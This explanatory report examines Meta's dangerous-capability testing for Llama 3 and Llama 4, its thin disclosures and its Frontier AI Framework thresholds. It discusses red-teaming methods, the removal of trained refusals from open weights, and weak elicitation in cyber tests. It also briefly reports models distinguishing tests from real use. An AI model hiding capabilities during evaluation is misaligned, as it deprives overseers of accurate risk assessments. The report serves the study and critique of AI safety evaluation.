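# Risk disclosures for Llama 4 under Meta's Frontier AI Framework

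## Llama 4 and how dangerous capabilities are tested

Llama 4 is a family of large language models from Meta. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two of them, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Two months earlier, it had published the Frontier AI Framework, a policy that sets the level of risk at which it will hold a model back. In the document that accompanied the models, Meta described tests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It concluded that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*). Meta gave no scores, and it stated no conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that Meta said it had tested for both kinds of threat and "didn't even share the results".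 Meta published some scores in September 2025.

### The models and their documents

Both models take in text and images and produce text and code. According to Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Scout has 109 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and Maverick has 400 billion, but each model uses only 17 billion at a time. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network consists of parallel sub-networks (the "experts") and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation a reply takes, and the total determines how much memory the machine needs. Meta says that a compressed version of Scout fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and that Maverick fits on a single server of these chips. Someone could therefore run either model in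 secret on one rented machine.

Meta announced a much larger model alongside these two, Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Behemoth was still in training and Meta did not release it, but Meta had already used it as a "teacher" for Maverick, which learned partly by imitating Behemoth's outputs. This technique transfers some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, that Meta later abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

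A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, performance, safety testing and limits. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) reproduces most of Meta's card for Llama 4, which is fairly specific about training and general ability. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words, or pieces of images) and Maverick on 22 trillion, using 7.38 million hours of chip time for the two models combined. Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3 model. The OSAI Index, which grades AI models for openness, found no research paper on Llama 4, so there was little information about its safety testing beyond the card and the launch announcement.

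### Open weights

A model's parameters are also called weights, and a release that lets people download them is called "open-weight". A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid connection. It can then watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten its filters, or withdraw the model. It can do none of these things with a copy on somebody else's machine. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that nobody can contain open-weight models after release, and that others can retrain them to get around the safeguards.

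Llama 4 has open weights but is not quite open source, because its licence restricts who may use it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, notes that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and that people and firms based in the European Union get no rights to the multimodal models except as end users of products that contain them. These terms restrain only people who intend to follow them. The download page asks for personal details, but Stanford CRFM judged that this does not seem to restrict access much. Both models remain available from Meta's *Llama 4* product page, and existing copies would keep working if Meta took the page down.

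All this makes testing before release more important. The developer of a closed model has other checks besides the pre-launch test and can fix a mistake later, but the decision to release open weights is made once and has to hold for uses nobody has tried yet, including retraining on new data and use with tools that don't exist at the time. A developer might try to weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of a US government report on open weights, considers this and finds that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work is limited. Open models also don't necessarily trail far behind the strongest closed ones. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the gap at less than a year.

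Open release also helps with testing because it lets the broader community inspect and assess a model independently, as Meta argues in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to the Frontier AI Framework. This inspection helps with the next model, but it comes too late to change the decision to release the current one.

### Refusal and ability

A model that declines a user's request for help with a nerve agent may still be able to give useful help, so its behaviour and its capability need different tests.

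A refusal test measures whether a model is willing to help with harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes one in which the developer asks the model for help with serious crimes, including ransomware attacks and making chemical or biological weapons. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether the model could help someone cause severe harm if it tried. Righetti (2025) calls such evaluations a key component of the safety policies that AI companies have adopted. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to write these policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies, including Meta, had published one by December 2025.

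The difference matters a lot for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. A good refusal score is therefore evidence about the model as Meta released it, but little evidence about what a modified copy could do. A capability evaluation should ideally use a version of the model without safety training, which Meta now says it typically does. Developers also have commercial reasons to want fewer refusals. Meta advertised that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, though these figures have no bearing on weapons.

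### Kinds of evaluation

The dangerous capability evaluation that is easiest to run is a set of knowledge questions, often multiple choice, on subjects such as virology or laboratory troubleshooting. Testers can run thousands of them automatically and compare the results with human experts' scores. It is harder to judge from a score how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on several biology tests, but OpenAI still placed it below its threshold for high risk. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not explain why. Written questions also don't test manual skill, and much of what can go wrong in making a pathogen happens during hands-on lab work.

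Agentic tasks are closer to real work. The tester gives the model a goal and some tools, and the model acts in steps, looking at the result of each before choosing the next. Most of these tests involve hacking, where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. The tests also go out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular released a new set in June 2026, which measures whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, raise its level of access there and reach a restricted network.

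In red teaming, people improvise attacks on a model as an adversary would. The Llama 4 model card describes a team of specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning systems and content integrity, who tried to extract harmful information or reprogram the model to behave harmfully. Meta also used GOAT, an automated system that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. Red teaming can find problems that any fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend on who took part and for how long. Much of it also tests whether safeguards hold, which is closer to measuring what the model refuses to do than what it is able to do.

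An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the resources already available, so it needs a control group without the model. In an invented example, 200 untrained volunteers attempt a laboratory procedure. Ten of the 100 who may use only the internet succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 who may also use the model. The uplift is 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points, or 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 as a ratio. Without the control group, an observer might attribute all 15 successes to the model, although about 10 would have been expected with the internet alone.

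*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory, and its results were inconclusive. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

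The study had only nine successes in all, too few to show that the model gave no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which covers anything from a serious hindrance to more than a doubling. Results for individual steps and tasks showed signs of modest help. A larger share of the model group got through at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, also with wide uncertainty.

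Results differ for tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The two results are compatible, since a beginner who gets a correct protocol from a model may still be unable to carry it out. However, they mean that a company's choice of test can largely determine what it concludes. Neither experiment is evidence about Llama 4 in particular.

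### Elicitation

All of these methods depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The best-known example of what happens without it involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests Meta published in 2024 that includes small programs with planted security flaws for a model to exploit. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

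Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the set-up unrealistically hard. It required the model to read a whole source file and reply at once with the single input that would break the program, with no room to write out its reasoning. They let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger, and they counted a task as solved if any of several independent attempts worked. On tests of buffer overflows, a common flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 over ten. Repetition alone explains little of this gain, because twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt reached only 0.20. A second group of tests showed a smaller gain, part of which came from an unintended shortcut in the puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo's best score on those tests fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when the shortcut was removed.

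Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to professional security researchers. So Meta's conclusion may well have been right at the time, but its scores could not support it.

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers bringing it out. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill, and that models without the skill always score low. If a clumsy set-up also gives low scores to 80% of the models that have the skill, a low score only reduces the probability that the model has it from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%. With a careful set-up that misses only 10% of them, the same score reduces it to about 9%. A reader who sees the score but not the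 set-up can't tell how much the score reduces the probability, and a reader who sees neither has to rely on the developer's word.

Open weights make the problem worse, because people who download a model can keep improving their prompts and tools long after the developer's testers have stopped. Uplift studies have the same problem. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. Better tools may not solve a newer problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

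### Timeline

- **23 July 2024:** Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) publish CyberSecEval 3, with Meta's security tests of the Llama 3 models.
- **3 February 2025:** Meta issues version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework, a date recorded in AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*.
- **5 April 2025:** Meta releases Scout and Maverick.
- **9 June 2025:** Stein-Perlman criticises AI companies' evaluation reports, and Meta's lack of one.
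- **September 2025:** Meta publishes dangerous capability scores for Llama 4.
- **December 2025:** Stanford CRFM grades Meta's transparency.
- **2026:** Meta replaces its framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

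## What Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models whose largest member had 405 billion parameters. Meta rated this model on a par with GPT-4 and said it had assessed the risks before release. According to Meta, internal and outside experts had stress-tested the models in areas including cybersecurity and catastrophic risks.

Two papers dated the same day describe Meta's risk testing of Llama 3, and critics later judged the Llama 4 card against them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole family and spends about two pages on cyber, chemical and biological risk. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's cyber tests at much greater length. Three days after the release, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy published a critique titled *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama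 3.1*.

### The chemical and biological study

Meta ran an uplift study to test whether Llama 3 made people better at planning a chemical or biological attack. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering the main stages from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Meta recruited people with some relevant scientific or operational experience and sorted them by skill. Members of "low-skill" teams had no formal training, while members of "moderate-skill" teams had some training and practical experience. No team consisted of specialists, so the study has little bearing on whether the model would help an expert.

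The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDFs, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. This set-up gave the model more help than it had in most of Meta's cyber tests.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan at four stages of the attack, using criteria such as scientific accuracy, level of detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding. To reduce bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically score separately, see the others' scores and then revise their own. Meta then combined the results into one score per plan.

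Meta found "no significant uplift" from Llama 3. The result was the same for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. After discussing the results with the experts, Meta judged that the release had a low risk of increasing "ecosystem risk" from chemical and biological weapons, which seems to mean the risk beyond what existing resources already create.

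This is a sound design, but Meta published almost none of the results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report the number of participants or teams, the scores for either group, the estimated difference between the groups or a confidence interval. Meta did not name the experts or say whether they knew which teams had used the model. It also did not say whether the teams used a version of Llama 3 trained to refuse dangerous requests. If the teams did use such a version, refusals could have hidden some of the uplift.

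The number of teams matters most because it determines how large a benefit a study could miss and still report "no significant uplift". A study that compares two groups of n teams each at the conventional 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 10 teams in each group, that difference is 1.25 standard deviations, so the average team with the model would have to beat about 89% of the control teams. The study would often miss a smaller benefit. With 200 teams in each group, the difference is 0.28 standard deviations, and the average team with the model would only have to beat about 61%.

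These group sizes are invented, since Meta's are unknown. Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which is a calculation of this kind, and says its sample was large enough. But it did not report the smallest effect the study could detect. The subgroup results are even harder to interpret, because each comparison uses fewer teams and can detect only larger effects.

Meta had good reason to keep the scenarios and plans secret, because a high-scoring plan for a biological attack is dangerous to publish. That reason hardly applies to the number of teams or the average difference in their scores.

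### Phishing

Spear phishing is fraud by messages tailored to a particular person. To test models' ability to do this, Wan and colleagues used one language model to generate detailed victim profiles and another to play each victim. The model under test had to gain the victim's trust, then persuade them to do something harmful, such as installing malware or revealing their company's security details. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 without refusal training and ran 250 test cases for each model. A judge model scored the conversations.

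Four people also graded a sample without knowing which model had produced each conversation. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, another open-weight model. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89), although they graded only ten cases per model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the judge counted 14% of the 405B model's attempts as successful and 24% of the 70B model's. Oddly, the smaller model did better. Llama 3 70B was also both the victim and the judge, so versions of the same model filled all three roles when it was tested, which may have favoured it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

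Meta concluded that the Llama 3 models could probably help scale up moderately convincing phishing campaigns, but were unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available to the public. This conclusion is about added risk, so it would hold even if every model compared were effective at fraud.

### Autonomous attacks

A second test examined whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. The researchers had it attack a Windows server from a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. They had deliberately weakened the server, for instance by giving one account a guessable password, and they gave the model five leaked username and password pairs, one of which worked. In each of 100 rounds, the model issued a command and read the output. The researchers checked its progress against a list of steps based on reports about real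 ransomware groups.

Wan and colleagues mention 85 test runs in their main text, but their appendix shows that only 43 used Llama models (20 with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B). The rest used GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B, an open-weight model from China.

The Llama models efficiently found open ports and active services, and the 70B model completed over half of the low-sophistication challenges. The 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several moderate-difficulty challenges. No model completed a high-risk challenge, and every attempt to run an exploit failed. Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low.

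That was a reasonable reading of what the models did, but 23 runs is a small number. A model that fails all 23 could still have a true success rate as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can make many more than 23 attempts. The researchers also tried only three versions of the instructions, and didn't use prompting techniques that get a model to plan or reason step by step. They wrote that attackers who put more work into prompts, further training or supporting software might do better.

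### Human hackers with and without the model

The third test was an uplift study with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but little or no experience of hacking. Each volunteer first spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with only the internet for help. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour on a different machine of similar difficulty, with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control of the machine, and reviewed the volunteers' terminal records to see which phases they had completed.

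The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. In phases they reached both times, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value for novices was 0.34, so a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the model had no effect. No novice completed all four phases on either machine.

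Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour because they had already practiced for an hour. Some sessions also overran into other meetings, which could have hidden a benefit. Wan and colleagues list both problems and several others, and say that the sample was smaller than they wanted. They also say that the study could detect only large effects and that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about what caused the novices' gain.

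*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* omits most of this caution. The study found a modest gain among novices that it could neither confirm nor rule out, but the paper says that novices and experts alike showed "insignificant uplift" over the open internet. Someone who read only the paper would probably conclude that Meta had found the model almost no help to hackers.

For all three kinds of misuse, Wan and colleagues recommend that companies hosting Llama 3 run it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that detects and blocks harmful requests. This does not stop misuse by someone running a private copy.

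### The exploitation puzzles and the re-test

Meta's fourth cyber test came from an earlier paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024). The paper presented a program that generates puzzles, each a small piece of software with a planted security flaw. The program also generates an input that triggers the flaw, so every puzzle has a solution. It can generate new puzzles at any time, which prevents a model from passing by remembering answers from its training.

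In a typical buffer overflow puzzle, the program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the user's input but does not check the input's length. Input that is too long overwrites a number stored next to that memory. A model gets half marks for changing the number and full marks for changing it to a value in the required range. Getting a value in that range takes some arithmetic, which the original prompt gave the model no room to write out.

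Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow puzzles, and most also scored zero on puzzles about attacking databases. Meta's researchers played down the threat because of scores like these, but they expected scores to rise as models got better at general coding.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand published their re-test of the buffer overflow puzzles. They gave each attempt up to 16 steps, used software to check whether it had worked, and tested three models besides GPT-4 Turbo:

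| Model | Score in Meta's paper | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 10 attempts | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand needed models that were good at using tools, and they chose two from OpenAI and two from Google, but no Llama model. The jump from 5% to 100% is therefore evidence about Meta's test and about GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't show how well Llama 3 would have done with the same help.

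The gains also differed greatly between models. When Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt once, all four models scored between 0.00 and 0.02. With tools and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.04. A weak set-up can therefore hide differences between models as well as their absolute ability. This weakens the argument that a model is safe to release because it scores no higher than its rivals, since it may still be far more capable than they are when a skilled person uses it.

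Small choices by the testers also had large effects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over twenty attempts with tools, but up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. On a harder set of memory puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when they added software that detects memory errors more consistently. The model had the same prompt and no new tools, so this gain came from better measurement. Reasoning and tools then raised the score only to 0.36, although they helped more over repeated attempts.

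The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit has worked can discard nineteen failures and keep one success. Bhatt and colleagues gave a model each puzzle several times and averaged the scores, but such an attacker has no reason to care about the average.

The puzzles were a poor guide to how dangerous a model was, whether it scored low or high on them. Bhatt and colleagues had written that solving such puzzles reliably would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo then solved one set reliably, but this did not make it a dangerous hacker. Glazunov and Brand point out that real security research is very different. The puzzles always contain a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, while much of the work on real software is deciding where to look in a large and complicated system.

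### How CyberSecEval 3 dealt with the re-test

Wan and colleagues published CyberSecEval 3 about a month later. In it, they cite the re-test, acknowledge that it improved scores by up to 20 times, and list the lack of such methods as a limitation of their own work. They still gave Llama 3 the same puzzles in the original way, with one prompt and no tools. Llama 3 405B scored 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and they described this as incremental progress, not a breakthrough.

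Llama 3 405B had just beaten GPT-4 Turbo under the weaker conditions, which could have been a reason for more testing. GPT-4 Turbo had gone from almost nothing to full marks on the buffer overflow puzzles. Llama 3 405B might have improved as much with tools, or it might have gained very little, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Wan and colleagues left the question for future work. They also wrote that real vulnerability research requires many steps of reasoning and feedback from analysis tools, and that this was beyond current models, although Glazunov and Brand had just shown models doing a simple version of it on toy programs.

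A month is a short time to rebuild a test, and Meta openly acknowledged the gap. But it released the weights on the same day as the paper, without waiting for better tests.

### What readers could check

Readers could check much of the cyber work because Meta published the code for its automated tests, including the phishing simulation, the autonomous attacks and the exploitation puzzles. Anyone with enough computing power could run these tests on the released models. Glazunov and Brand could expose the weakness of the exploitation scores because Meta had published the puzzles.

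A reader with the code could also look into discrepancies between Meta's figures. One test measures how often a model agrees to write malicious code for a computer it can access. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a rate of 10.4% for Llama 3 405B, while Wan and colleagues give 1%. Neither paper's account of the test explains the difference.

The hacking study with volunteers is harder to repeat, but its appendix gives the number of phases the novices completed, the p-values, the marking criteria and a long list of weaknesses. With these details, a reader can reject Meta's summary and draw a more cautious conclusion.

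Readers could assess little of the chemical and biological weapons study beyond its design. They had to trust Meta that the sample was large enough, the experts scored the plans fairly and the difference between the groups was small. To repeat the experiment, they would have had to recruit their own teams and experts and write their own scenarios.

Readers also had to trust Meta's judgement about what counted as safe enough. Meta called the chemical and biological risk low, but did not specify in either paper how much uplift would have led it to withhold the weights. Without a standard set in advance, readers could not have determined whether Llama 3 had passed, even from a full table of scores.

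## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4. The framework lists six catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent and sets three levels of risk, each with a rule about release. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps an unofficial plain-text copy, so anyone can compare Meta's later conduct with the framework's wording. But the framework contains almost no numbers, and Meta itself decides whether a model has met it.

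### The commitment made in Seoul

Meta had promised to write such a document in May 2024, when it signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The signatories would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable without mitigation, explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and give examples. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below the threshold. The signatories also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

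The commitments were voluntary. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy commends Meta for keeping its promise and for acknowledging that some models may be too dangerous to release, but points out that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own rules. California has since passed SB 53, which fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

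Meta's framework is also slightly unclear about which models it covers. Its opening section applies to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, the same phrase the signatories used in Seoul, but the appendix defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. A model that only equals the best available therefore meets the first definition but not the second. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta rated on a par with GPT-4, was such a model.

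### Outcomes and capabilities

Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. For example, METR quotes an Anthropic threshold that a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes. It first names a catastrophic outcome, then describes one or more threat scenarios, each an essential part of a path to that outcome. For each scenario, it lists the enabling capabilities a model would need to make the scenario possible. The risk level depends on how much the model would help someone carry out the scenario.

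Meta gives several reasons for basing the framework on outcomes rather than skills. The same skill can serve good and bad purposes, so Meta wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", which could hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. It also expects a list of outcomes to last longer than a list of skills, because the technology changes faster than the disasters people want to prevent. Keeping the list short lets Meta concentrate on the most urgent dangers.

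Outcomes, however, are harder to test than capabilities. A tester can find out fairly quickly whether a model solves a set of hacking exercises, but whether it would cause a break-in at a real company also depends on the company's defences, the attacker's skill and the attacker's other tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes outcome-based thresholds as a possible compromise between measuring computing power, which is easy but a poor guide to danger, and estimating risk directly, which nobody can yet do reliably.

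The two approaches differ less in practice than in name, because Anthropic's capability threshold refers to a harmful use and Meta's first tests measure capabilities.

### The four criteria

An outcome has to meet four criteria to enter Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario on that path that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
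- **Net new:** The tools and resources that people already have are not enough to bring about the outcome on the scale, at the cost or by the kind of attacker that Meta describes.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the effects at once, or could not prevent them because no feasible remedy exists.

The third criterion rules out many harms because it requires them to be new. Criminals already break into companies and defraud people, so these harms qualify only in a new form, such as an attack that runs without human help at a fraction of the usual cost. The fourth criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still correct.

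All six outcomes Meta chose involve people misusing a model. None involves an AI system escaping its developer's control, which the Center for AI Policy found strange given that experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of 2025. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover AI that automates AI research. Meta considers automated research only as a way a model could become more capable in the areas its framework covers. Meta says it prefers to focus on urgent outcomes over a wide range of theoretical risks.

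The list can change, and Meta says it will hold periodic workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to look for new outcomes and scenarios. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta was the only one of twelve companies to commit to looking for new kinds of risk after release or to updating its risk models with what it found.

### The six outcomes

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example enabling capabilities |
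|---|---|---|
| **Cyber 1:** Automated break-in, from start to finish, at a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice | The model completes an attack such as ransom or large-scale theft of trade secrets, for much less than the black-market price and/or in a short time | Reliable success at complex hacking challenges, at the level of a professional |
| **Cyber 2:** Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average, again cheaply and/or quickly | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code bases |
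| **Cyber 3:** Widespread economic damage from long-running fraud at scale | The model automates whole scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the black-market price | Planning and completing long tasks, using software tools and screen interfaces |
| **CB 1:** Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough scientific and operational ability for complex chemical and biological work, or can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | Graduate-level science, PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty, explaining science to lay readers, reproducing protocols, interpreting data |
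| **CB 2:** Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production, or improves a medium-impact agent to the same level | PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty, use of biological design tools |
| **CB 3:** Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up work on a new agent | PhD-level skill in the relevant specialty, use of biological design tools |

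Meta deliberately keeps the scenarios this general and withholds the full list of steps and enabling capabilities because it says it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. This is a sensible precaution for biological weapons, where a detailed list of what an attacker lacks could help the attacker. But outsiders therefore can't reconstruct Meta's tests or know whether the hacking challenges in the first row test one of two enabling capabilities for Cyber 1 or one of ten.

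The cyber outcomes set a high bar. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a Cyber 1 attack as a low-probability event that would first require several other advances. They worry that a company watching for such an event could miss the ways AI improves ordinary attacks. The paper's introduction also contains evidence that the event is becoming more likely. In a spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, an AI system carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

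### How Meta assesses a model

Meta divides the process into three stages: anticipating what a model will be able to do, testing it and applying mitigations, and deciding on release. As an example for Cyber 1, suppose Meta is training a model called M and plans to release its weights. The figures that follow are invented.

Meta begins by estimating M's abilities, uses and computing needs. It compares these with those of its own and other companies' models to find a "reference class" of similar models, here Meta's previous model and two from rivals. It then tracks M against this class throughout development. If Meta expected M to go well beyond the current frontier, it would also run a threat modelling exercise at this point to look for new dangers.

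The first tests use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Meta calls them an "absence validation test" because they check whether M lacks a skill the attack requires. M solves 12 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Meta's reviewers judge this score too low for M to carry out the attack, so training continues.

Meta typically repeats its tests as a model nears or completes training. M now solves 31 of 40, and the reviewers decide it may be capable of the attack. Meta then has to test the scenario directly. Its testers build a fully patched copy of a company network and give M the kinds of tools a real attacker could add. They also run an uplift study, in which experienced hackers attack the network with and without M.

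Suppose M gets into the network in 6 of 20 attempts but never reaches the valuable data. It has not completed the scenario, so it is not critical risk. In the uplift study, the hackers take five days with M and nine without it. M is high risk if Meta's experts consider this difference significant, and moderate risk otherwise.

Suppose instead that M steals the data in 8 of 20 attempts, and that each attempt costs $300 in computing. A successful attack then costs $300 ÷ 0.4 = $750 on average. If criminals charge $20,000 for the same service, M completes the scenario for much less than the black-market price. Whether M is critical then depends on whether anything else could have done the same and whether Meta can mitigate the risk.

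Meta then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation. Its examples of mitigation are further training, filters against misuse, sanctions screening, blocking by location, and staged release. Several of these work only while Meta controls access to the model. Meta says it assesses risk for the planned type of release, so the same model could be moderate risk as a hosted service and high risk as an open-weight model.

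Finally, the research or product team reviews the residual risk, with a wider group of reviewers if needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing or mitigation, or approves the release.

Meta also weighs a model's benefits at this stage if its risk is below critical. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that announced the framework, argued that open-sourcing AI was "not optional" if America was to keep its lead in technology and protect its national security. High-risk models are also below critical, but Meta's rule is not to release them. Benefits presumably affect the choice of mitigations and the type of release without overriding this rule, though Meta could have made this clearer.

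Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 75% for how clearly it defines its release decisions, the same score as five other companies. They gave it 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit, because the framework does not require anyone independent to check the decision. These scores measure what companies have written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

### The three thresholds

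| Level | Definition | Action | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | The model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out one or more threat scenarios potentially sufficient for a catastrophic outcome, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context" | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| **High** | The model "provides significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but does not enable any scenario potentially sufficient for a catastrophic outcome | Do not release; use mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team |
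| **Moderate** | The model "would not provide significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

Moderate is the lowest risk level, so it includes models that pose almost no risk as well as those just short of providing significant uplift. For a company that releases weights, the line between moderate and high matters most, because a model rated high must stay inside the company.

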